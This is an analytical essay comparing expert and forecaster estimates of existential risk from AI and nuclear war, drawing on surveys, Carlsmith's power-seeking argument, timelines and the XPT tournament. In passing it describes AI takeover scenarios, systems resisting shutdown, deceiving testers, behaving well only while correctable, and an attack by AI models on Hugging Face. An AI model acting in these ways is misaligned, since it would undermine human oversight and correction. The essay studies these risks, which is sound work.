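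Field also asked respondents how well they knew several AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system would pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping itself running, whatever its final goal. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to think the risks were overstated. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments.

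There is little evidence that ignorance of the arguments is the main cause of scepticism about AI risk. The correlation between familiarity and respondents' answers is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought they could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the familiar group had only about 25 people, and as many as ten could have been safety researchers, who chose their career because they take the risk seriously. Field also had respondents read a short passage, either an argument about the dangers of advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and none of the passages changed opinions significantly. If ignorance were the main cause, reading an argument should have had more effect.

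Field asked for levels of agreement and not for probabilities, so the study can't say how much lower an unfamiliar researcher's estimate would be.

### An audience that chose to come

People surveyed at Harvard University in March 2026 gave answers ten times as high as the AI researchers' answers to almost the same question. The survey accompanied a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the talk.

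The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band before the talk to the 60–80% band afterwards. The talk had the largest effect on people who had heard little about the subject, 60% of whom moved to a higher band. Of the ten self-described experts, two moved to a lower band and none moved to a higher one.

Respondents gave their high initial answers before the talk, so the talk can't have caused them. The wording explains some of the result, because Kestin and Soares added an assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents also chose from seven bands, only one of which was below 5%, and this may have made low answers look extreme. AI had also advanced since 2023. But people who attend a talk with that title are unlikely to be typical, even at the same university. Before the talk, 93%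 of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey that used the same sentence.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this audience was self-selected, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a representative sample of experts. Self-selection can be harder to notice when a journalist or campaigner collects statements from people who have chosen to speak about extinction.

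### What is missing from a p(doom)

The best-known estimates come from prominent individuals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reproduces a list from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. The estimates range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, with 20% for Yoshua Bengio and about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, so even people who understand the technology disagree.

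The statements behind these figures describe different events, though the figures look comparable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Klainerman gives figures from three other researchers.

| Person | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None |
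| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years |

Amodei's figure may not be an estimate of existential catastrophe, because a civilisation could go catastrophically wrong and still recover. Only the last two figures can be converted to yearly chances. These are at least 1% and about 33%, and the 33% applies only if the world does nothing to slow down.

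People also drop conditions when they repeat an estimate. Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, spoke out in September 2026 after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the danger of superintelligence. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) includes no condition. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Hubinger considered the current risk low, and the 10% applied to a future without proper safeguards. If so, someone who thought there was an even chance of adequate safeguards would put the overall risk nearer 5%.

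Two people with the same p(doom) may expect different things. Growiec and Prettner show that a p(doom) of about 20% can come from someone who thinks transformative AI may never arrive but would be hard to control, or from someone who is sure it will arrive and fairly confident people can control it.

Company leaders have reasons both to overstate and to understate the risk. A high estimate makes their products sound powerful and can support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, while a low one reassures customers and may keep regulators away. Growiec and Prettner point out that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all mentioned fairly high figures while continuing to build the technology. They may still be sincere, since someone who expected rivals to build it anyway might continue in the hope of doing it more safely. Commercial motives also poorly explain the concern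 of Coxon, who gave up a job over the danger, and of academics with nothing to sell. Incentives are a reason to trust an estimate less, as is the claim that arms experts exaggerate, but neither can be used to produce a better estimate.

### The sceptics' reasons

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models are not a route to human-level intelligence, and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. On this view, people would choose the goals of capable machines and make them safe step by step, as engineers did with jet engines. The main counterargument, known as instrumental convergence, is that even a machine with no desire to dominate could resist being switched off, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. About half of Field's respondents expected advanced systems to develop drives towards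 self-preservation and control.

Klainerman doubts that AI can improve itself without people directing the work. Existing systems can improve parts of their own software, but only within a framework that people designed and towards objectives that people set. Klainerman compares this to the search for the origin of life, in which chemists have made many of a cell's components but, after seventy years, can't get them to sustain one another. Klainerman thinks optimisation can solve a problem that someone has already posed, but that nobody has explained how it could produce a new framework such as calculus or quantum mechanics. AI's recent success in mathematics doesn't refute this, because people had already posed the famous problems. But it does show that AI can quickly do what experts thought was decades away.

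Some of these reasons are stronger evidence for a low chance in the next few years than for a low chance overall. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing methods can produce AI that outperforms the best human scientists, and 42% thought such AI was too far away to worry about. If the skeptics are right, the yearly chance is tiny now but could rise if someone finds a better method.

Klainerman's argument also does not apply to misuse, which doesn't require AI with goals of its own. Klainerman thinks the most urgent dangers come from people who use AI to concentrate power, manipulate others or exercise force. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) consulted security experts after Coxon's resignation. They take a similarly practical view, arguing that incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

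### Who is an expert on something that has never happened?

The nuclear specialists in the 2024 survey had spent years studying arsenals, crises and the governments that might go to war. Although they had no experience of a war between nuclear powers, their expertise covered most of the steps that could lead to one. AI researchers know how their systems work, but whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on companies, regulators and armies. Only about 10% of the AI Impacts respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Surveying only that 10% would give better-informed answers but would also select people who may have entered the subject because they were worried.

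The AI Impacts survey took about 15 minutes, while participants in the 2024 nuclear surveys spent a median of nine hours. Lugar's survey of specialists on nuclear risk had a 64% response rate, more than four times that of the AI Impacts survey.

In 2022, 36% of respondents to a survey of computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the target population responded, according to Grace and colleagues. The result doesn't give a probability for either risk, because people could call an event plausible whether they thought its probability was 1% or 50%.

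The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025 with 339 experts. The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so its results can separate changes of mind from changes in who answers. The AI Impacts surveys can't, because each one draws on a new set of authors.

The AI researchers and the nuclear experts gave similar answers. The AI researchers' figure for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as the nuclear experts' median for 10 million deaths by 2045. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points in one survey and 17.5 in the other. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the events differ enormously in severity and only one question set a deadline, so 5% may partly be what specialists tend to say about any disaster they consider unlikely but can't dismiss.

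## Building an AI estimate from stages and timelines

When an AI researcher answers 5% in a survey, readers can't see the reasoning behind the number. Some forecasters show theirs by splitting the path to catastrophe into steps. They estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. Hellman's estimate for a war over Cuba works the same way, except that he could base the first step on fifty years of history, while AI forecasters have to rely on judgment for every step.

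### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in 2021, and later researchers have built on its argument. It covers only the danger from AI systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended, and which seek power over people because power helps with almost any goal. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would involve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

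| Step, by 2070 | Chance if the earlier steps hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
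| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. For the first, Carlsmith thought that developers might train most power-seeking out of their systems, and that ordinary testing would expose many unsafe systems before anyone used them, unless the systems deceived their testers. The second allows for the difference between expensive damage and a permanent loss of control. The world could suffer a trillion dollars of damage, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and still recover.

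A 5.1% probability spread evenly over the 49 years to 2070 is 0.11% a year. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, or at least 0.22% a year, without publishing new figures for the steps. Small changes could account for the increase, since raising each of the first five figures by 6 to 11 percentage points doubles the product. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the original total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending on Carlsmith's mood and which arguments seemed most important.

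Splitting the argument up makes it easier to revise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides it into claims that researchers can study separately, such as whether a system can tell that it is in training. Carlsmith also invited readers to replace the 65% for feasibility with their own figure. Someone who thinks APS systems are now almost certain by 2070 could use 95%, which raises the total from 5.1% to 7.5%. Faster AI progress therefore raises Carlsmith's total by about half at most, although it can raise the chance of catastrophe in the next few years much more.

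### Do more steps make the answer too low?

Critics object that anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and someone who never goes above 90% for any step will give six near-certain steps at most a 53% chance of all happening, and ten steps at most 35%.

It is also hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. By the time AI systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage, developers, testers and regulators will all have failed at least once, so they would probably be more likely to fail again than they seem today. A forecaster who ignores this might give the next step 20% when 40% would be right, which halves the final estimate.

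A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and treats the 5% as a lower bound. Power-seeking that doesn't follow the six steps could add a percentage point or two. The estimate excludes misuse of AI by people.

To test the rest of the objection, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps: a 65% chance that APS systems become feasible, a 35% chance that safe ones are much harder to build, and a 20% chance that unsafe ones then disempower humanity. The product is 4.6%, almost the same as the six-step result. As Carlsmith admits, this is a weak test, because he chose all the numbers and already knew the earlier result.

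Asking for a single overall probability can make the answer too high, because a catastrophe may require several things to go wrong and someone who pictures one vivid story can easily forget how many. The AI Impacts survey offers some support for this. Its respondents gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction through AI in general, even though the second includes the first. Long chains of stages probably lower estimates and vivid stories probably raise them, but no one has measured either effect for AI catastrophe. Asking other people who know the argument for a direct forecast is a partial check.

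### Samotsvety's forecast

The Samotsvety forecasters, who estimated the nuclear risk to London in March 2022, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings. Almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by 2070, though their organiser had expected a lot of scepticism. Samotsvety (2022), published in September, combined forecasts from 11 members into a 25% chance that AI with goals of its own would take over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe came before APS systems.

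The 25% figure assumes that nothing else wrecks civilisation first, so it is slightly higher than an unconditional one. If there were a 5% chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, did so, the unconditional figure would be about 24%. A 25% chance over 78 years is equivalent to a constant risk of 0.37% a year.

The group also gave an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100, which implies about a 31% chance of a takeover once such AI exists. When asked directly, the forecasters gave a 38% chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The matching figure from Carlsmith's original numbers, without the feasibility step, is 7.9%.

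The forecasters' estimates of the probability of a takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group pooled them in the same way as its London forecasts, which gave 25%. Five of the 11 forecasters had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading global risk, before they joined. Their combined estimate was 14%, which is lower but still high enough to suggest that the movement's influence doesn't account for the whole result. But these five had joined a group with many members who were already worried, and they had all been encouraged to study an argument for concern. Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about the original report, because Carlsmith discussed the subject most with friends and colleagues who had chosen to work on it.

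### When the relevant AI might arrive

Neither estimate shows which years are dangerous, so a forecaster also needs a timeline, which gives the probability of the relevant AI arriving in each year.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made its timelines much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

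Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7 times. They then kept only the runs of their existing simulation of AI development that matched this speed. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

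These methods agree fairly well, but several rely on the same recent acceleration at one company, Anthropic. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. At 1.3 times, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would be much weaker evidence for 2027.

The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one forecaster's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. At that point even the fastest of their models gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they inferred three months later. Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* found that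 forecasters in general have underestimated recent progress, so it isn't surprising that the corrections have been towards earlier dates.

### A yearly chance that peaks and falls

Let a be the chance that the relevant AI arrives in a given year, and c the chance that its arrival leads to catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe in that year is then a × c. To get the yearly probability, this has to be divided by the chance of having avoided a catastrophe so far:

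yearly probability = (a × c) / (1 − c × A)

A is the chance that the AI arrived in an earlier year. The division makes little difference when c is small.

The table below uses c = 10%, close to Carlsmith's original 7.9%. The fast timeline uses the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, a 50% chance of arrival in 2027, and puts half of the remaining probability in each later year. The slow timeline is invented for comparison and reaches a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2032.

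| Year | Fast: arrival | Fast: catastrophe | Slow: arrival | Slow: catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 5.0% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2028 | 25% | 2.6% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 2029 | 12.5% | 1.4% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 2030 | 6.3% | 0.7% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2031 | 3.1% | 0.3% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 2032 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 2033 | 0.8% | 0.09% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 2034 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2035 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 7% | 0.8% |
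| 2036 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Whole decade | 99.9% | 10% | 83% | 8.3% |

The choice of timeline changes the figure for 2027 by a factor of 25 but hardly changes the total for the decade, which depends mainly on c. With Samotsvety's 38% as c, the fast timeline would give 19% for 2027 and 38% for the decade.

Converting each total to a constant yearly chance would hide all of this. That chance would be about 1.0% under the fast timeline and 0.9% under the slow one. For 2027, it would be about a fifth of the fast timeline's risk and more than four times the slow timeline's.

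Even the slow timeline would have looked fast a few years ago. It gives a 23% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, whereas in 2022 Samotsvety gave AGI only a 32% chance within twenty years.

The chance of catastrophe falls after the peak because the AI will probably have arrived by then, in most cases without disaster. AI that arrives later is no safer. If the AI still hadn't arrived by January 2028, the fast timeline would put that year's risk at 5% again, not 2.6%.

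The model also assumes that all the danger falls in the year powerful AI arrives. If powerful systems carried a 0.5% risk in every later year, the yearly risk on the fast timeline would level off at around 0.5% instead of falling towards zero. In Gan's terms, the table includes step hazard but not state hazard.

Keeping c fixed is the least realistic assumption. An early arrival would give researchers less time to learn to control the systems and governments less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If c were 20% for the fast timeline and 5% for the slow one, the totals for the decade would be about 20% and 4%, and the figures for 2027 would differ by a factor of 100.

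### Forecasts with dates attached

Paul Christiano, who led safety work at OpenAI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought many people would probably die, but his definition doesn't require deaths.

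The opening statement contained no number, but a week later Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the danger over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more definite than his words, which could fit any figure above about 3%, since on a logarithmic scale such figures are closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano was speaking for himself, not for the board.

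His estimates also imply a lower bound for c. If developers go ahead at full speed, he expects roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and a takeover risk significantly above 10%. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, then c, the chance that superintelligence leads to a takeover, must be well above 30%. That is at least as high as Samotsvety's 31% and far above Carlsmith's 7.9%.

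Christiano's timeline has changed a great deal. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* page, for an earlier interview, lists timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 and calls them "relatively modest". The milestone may not have been exactly the same, but a change this large in one person's timeline is enough to raise the risk for the coming year many times over, even if c stays the same.

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade averages at least 1% a year, but he doesn't think the risk is spread evenly. According to a Chinese news report, TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, he worries less about present models than about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. If the whole 10% fell within three of the ten years, the risk would be about 3.5% in each of those years and almost zero in the other seven.

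The two forecasts are compatible on these numbers, but they describe different events. Hubinger's was about AI killing everyone, while the AI takeover Christiano described could leave people alive. Both forecasts also depend on what developers and governments do. Hubinger's figure applied to a future without proper safeguards, and Christiano's 10% already includes some chance that developers slow down.

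### If institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that institutions, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. If they are right, the date of the first superhuman AI researcher is a poor guide to when the danger arrives. A laboratory might reach that milestone in 2027, but hospitals, armies and power companies might take many more years to hand important decisions to AI. The risk would then be spread over more years and be lower in each one. The total risk might also be lower, because institutions would have time to notice failures and respond. Kapoor and Narayanan have argued that governments should ignore probabilities of this kind, so they probably wouldn't endorse any version of the table.

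Slow adoption protects people from some dangers better than others. An accident in an automated power grid can't happen until someone automates the grid. But Christiano argues in the interview with Patel that a system trained only inside a data centre could have abilities that people couldn't match or control. Such a system could be dangerous before hospitals and power companies adopted it. The disagreement is therefore about how much a very capable system could do before people gave it access to the wider world, which can't be tested directly on any existing AI.

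Forecasters also have less reason for confidence about institutions than about technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Most of its technical predictions held up, including the progression from chatbots to agents, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. In Carlsmith's chain, feasibility is mainly a technical question. Whether trillion-dollar damage would grow into a permanent loss of control depends heavily on governments and companies, so the 40% assigned to that step is much less well supported than a good forecasting record on AI capabilities might suggest.

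### Why AI incidents have not produced a rate

The nuclear estimates drew on false alarms and crises, and there are now AI incidents to consider too. According to TMTPost, Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, described a recent attack by AI models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as a warning to AI laboratories. The attack could be called a near miss, but there is no accepted way to measure how close it came to a catastrophe.

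Specialists disagree about how close the 1983 Soviet false alarm came to war, but they broadly agree on the steps that would have led there. There is no similar agreement about what the next step towards catastrophe would be after an attack on a website. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out one possible sequence in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* A hazard causes harm in the real world, the harm spreads widely, attempts to stop it fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and the survivors can't recover. They stress that each step needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole sequence. They don't give a probability for any step.

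The last link separates a catastrophe from an existential loss. Sienicki and Sienicki class a disaster as non-existential if people survive, civilisation keeps or can rebuild what it needs, and people keep or can regain real influence over the future. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 14% chance of trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking AI by 2070 but only a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, which leaves more than 8% for damage from which humanity recovers. A study of incidents would provide more evidence about the 14% figure than about the 5% figure.

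It could also miss some existential losses. People might gradually hand over decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back, without any attack or accident to record. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as a separate route, in which the final loss of control may follow years of apparently successful use.

The short record is another difficulty. Suppose that AI agents had caused 300 serious incidents in three years without a catastrophe. Laplace's rule would give a 1/302 chance of catastrophe per incident, and multiplying by 100 incidents a year would give a yearly chance of about 33%. With 3,000 incidents over the same three years, the result would still be about 33%. It depends almost entirely on the length of the record, so it provides very little information about AI.

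A longer record of incidents would help only if the systems stayed similar. American and Russian warning systems change slowly enough that a false alarm from the 1980s is still of some use in estimating today's risk. But an AI model may be obsolete within a year, and an incident involving a model that could not plan an attack is of little use in estimating the risk from a successor that can.

Incidents may also change the risk, as Nye argued about the Cuban missile crisis. Carlsmith expects serious AI failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents contributed to the decline of nuclear power in some countries. The years after a bad incident would then be safer than an estimate based on the incident alone would imply. But an AI system with long-term goals might behave well for as long as people could correct it, so a period without incidents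 might not mean that the systems are safe. Rapid progress would also leave less time to learn from each failure.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff instead collected groups of past events that might serve as rough comparisons for superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt to do this and thought that was largely because such AI has no real precedent. A forecaster can start from such comparisons, but choosing between them takes the same sort of judgement as choosing Carlsmith's probabilities.

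## The tournament that asked the same people about both risks

Most of the estimates so far come from people who considered only one of the two risks. If nuclear specialists and AI researchers give different figures, the gap could come from the risks, the people or the wording of the questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, is easier to interpret because the same people estimated both risks, using the same death tolls and dates.

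### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, swaps the two numbers.) Many more of the experts worked on AI than on nuclear weapons. About 30 AI experts answered the questions about AI catastrophe, but only 13 nuclear experts answered the matching nuclear questions.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the institute mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the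 institute asked them to explain their reasoning in writing. Teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

For questions about the next few years, the institute set money aside to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. That doesn't work for 2100, when most of the participants will be dead, so they gave their long-run forecasts without any reward for accuracy. They also predicted the median answers of the superforecasters and of the experts, for a separate reward.

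### Paying people to predict each other

This second task is called reciprocal scoring. Suppose five superforecasters privately put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 20%, so their median is 2%. Ana thinks the true chance is 12% and gives that as her own forecast, but she expects the superforecasters to be less worried and guesses that their median is 3%. Ben guesses that it is 10%. Ana's guess is off by one percentage point and Ben's by eight. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest making the prize inversely proportional to the square of the error, so Ana would receive 64 times as much as Ben.

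The hope is that people trying to predict what a group of careful forecasters will say will study the question carefully themselves. But participants could also win by agreeing on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They would win if they all said zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if they know that one of the three always does the modelling, the other two can win only by doing it too.

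That solution also assumes that everyone who does the work will reach the same answer. XPT participants worked for months and reached very different answers, so the method was less justified there than in the example.

There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works for short-range questions. Karger's team divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group had no reward for accuracy, one was paid for predicting what happened, and one was paid for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group. This doesn't show that the method works for rare events eighty years away.

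In the XPT, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth of their group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, while the median for all the AI experts was 12%. Skill at predicting others' answers may not be a good reason to trust the lower figures, though. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with each other. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. As in the 2024 nuclear survey, people with unusual views may also guess badly simply because they assume that others agree with them.

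### Nuclear war leads on catastrophe and AI on extinction

The table gives median forecasts at the end of the tournament. A catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity, here within five years.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
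| Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by then. By 2030, they thought nuclear weapons were fifty times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe and ten times as likely to cause extinction.

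The specialists' figures put AI ahead on both questions by 2050, but nuclear experts gave the nuclear figures and AI experts gave the AI figures, so the comparison has the same weakness as comparing two separate surveys. The weakness is smaller here because the 45 participating experts from other specific fields, who probably included most of the AI experts, also gave a median of 8% for nuclear catastrophe by 2100. The AI experts alone would therefore probably have put AI ahead.

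Turning the catastrophe forecasts into yearly chances for each period shows when the order changes.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: nuclear | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| Superforecasters: AI | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Nuclear experts: nuclear | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI experts: AI | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |

These figures are approximate because they come from subtracting one median from another. Still, both groups clearly expected the nuclear risk to stay fairly steady and the AI risk to rise sharply after 2030. The AI risk overtakes the nuclear risk in the 2030s or 2040s on the specialists' figures, but never does on the superforecasters' figures.

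Participants' spending choices didn't simply follow their probability estimates. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. The institute also asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total but that AI was more underfunded at the time.

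### Why the order reverses

For nuclear war to cause extinction, it has to kill a tenth of humanity and then nearly everyone else. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely participants thought extinction would be if a catastrophe happened.

| By 2100 | Share of catastrophes that end in extinction |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters: nuclear | 2% |
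| Nuclear experts: nuclear | 7% |
| Superforecasters: AI | 18% |
| AI experts: AI | 25% |

The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about half as likely as a nuclear one, but nearly ten times as likely to kill everyone if it happened. By their estimates, extinction from AI was therefore about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war.

Many participants doubted that nuclear weapons could kill everyone. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and attackers would have no reason to target isolated Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra. Only a severe nuclear winter could threaten people there, and participants disagreed about whether one would happen. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would.

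The doubters pointed out that nobody has been able to test the models. Modellers use soot and ash from volcanic eruptions as a guide to the smoke from burning cities, and the comparison may be poor. The results also depend on how many weapons explode, where, and in which season. One team noted that much of the research came from people who had campaigned for arms control, but added that it was hard to tell whether their campaigning had influenced the models or resulted from them.

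The two groups' nuclear figures differ by a factor of two for catastrophe and more than seven for extinction. The institute thinks this may mean the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear war. That is plausible, but nuclear winter also affects the catastrophe figure, because a war might not kill a tenth of humanity without a nuclear winter.

Participants also raised the possibility that people in remote places would survive an AI catastrophe. About two million people live in the Sahara, and one team argued that a hostile AI would have no more reason to hunt down isolated villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons. But this argument is weaker for AI than for nuclear war. A nuclear war stops when the weapons run out or the governments give up, whereas an AI system that saw people as a threat could keep going. It might also kill everyone as a side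 effect. One team gave the example of an AI that lowered atmospheric oxygen to stop metal from corroding.

### Four months of argument

The institute hoped that the two groups would persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. Human extinction from AI by 2100 was one of the few questions where the groups moved closer. The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve.

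Even this movement may not have come from persuasion. About half of the experts dropped out during the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the final median came partly from a different set of people. Karger doubts that this changed the final results much, because those who stayed hardly changed their minds and those who left probably wouldn't have either. News about AI during those months may also have affected the answers.

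Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* blamed the format. They had argued through written comments in teams of about a dozen people, most of them using anonymous usernames. One participant remembered waiting more than a week for replies and having forgotten the details by then. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements properly. Karger saw arguments of very mixed quality. In one, an expert cited the probabilities in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster answered that these were only one person's opinion, and the discussion made no further progress.

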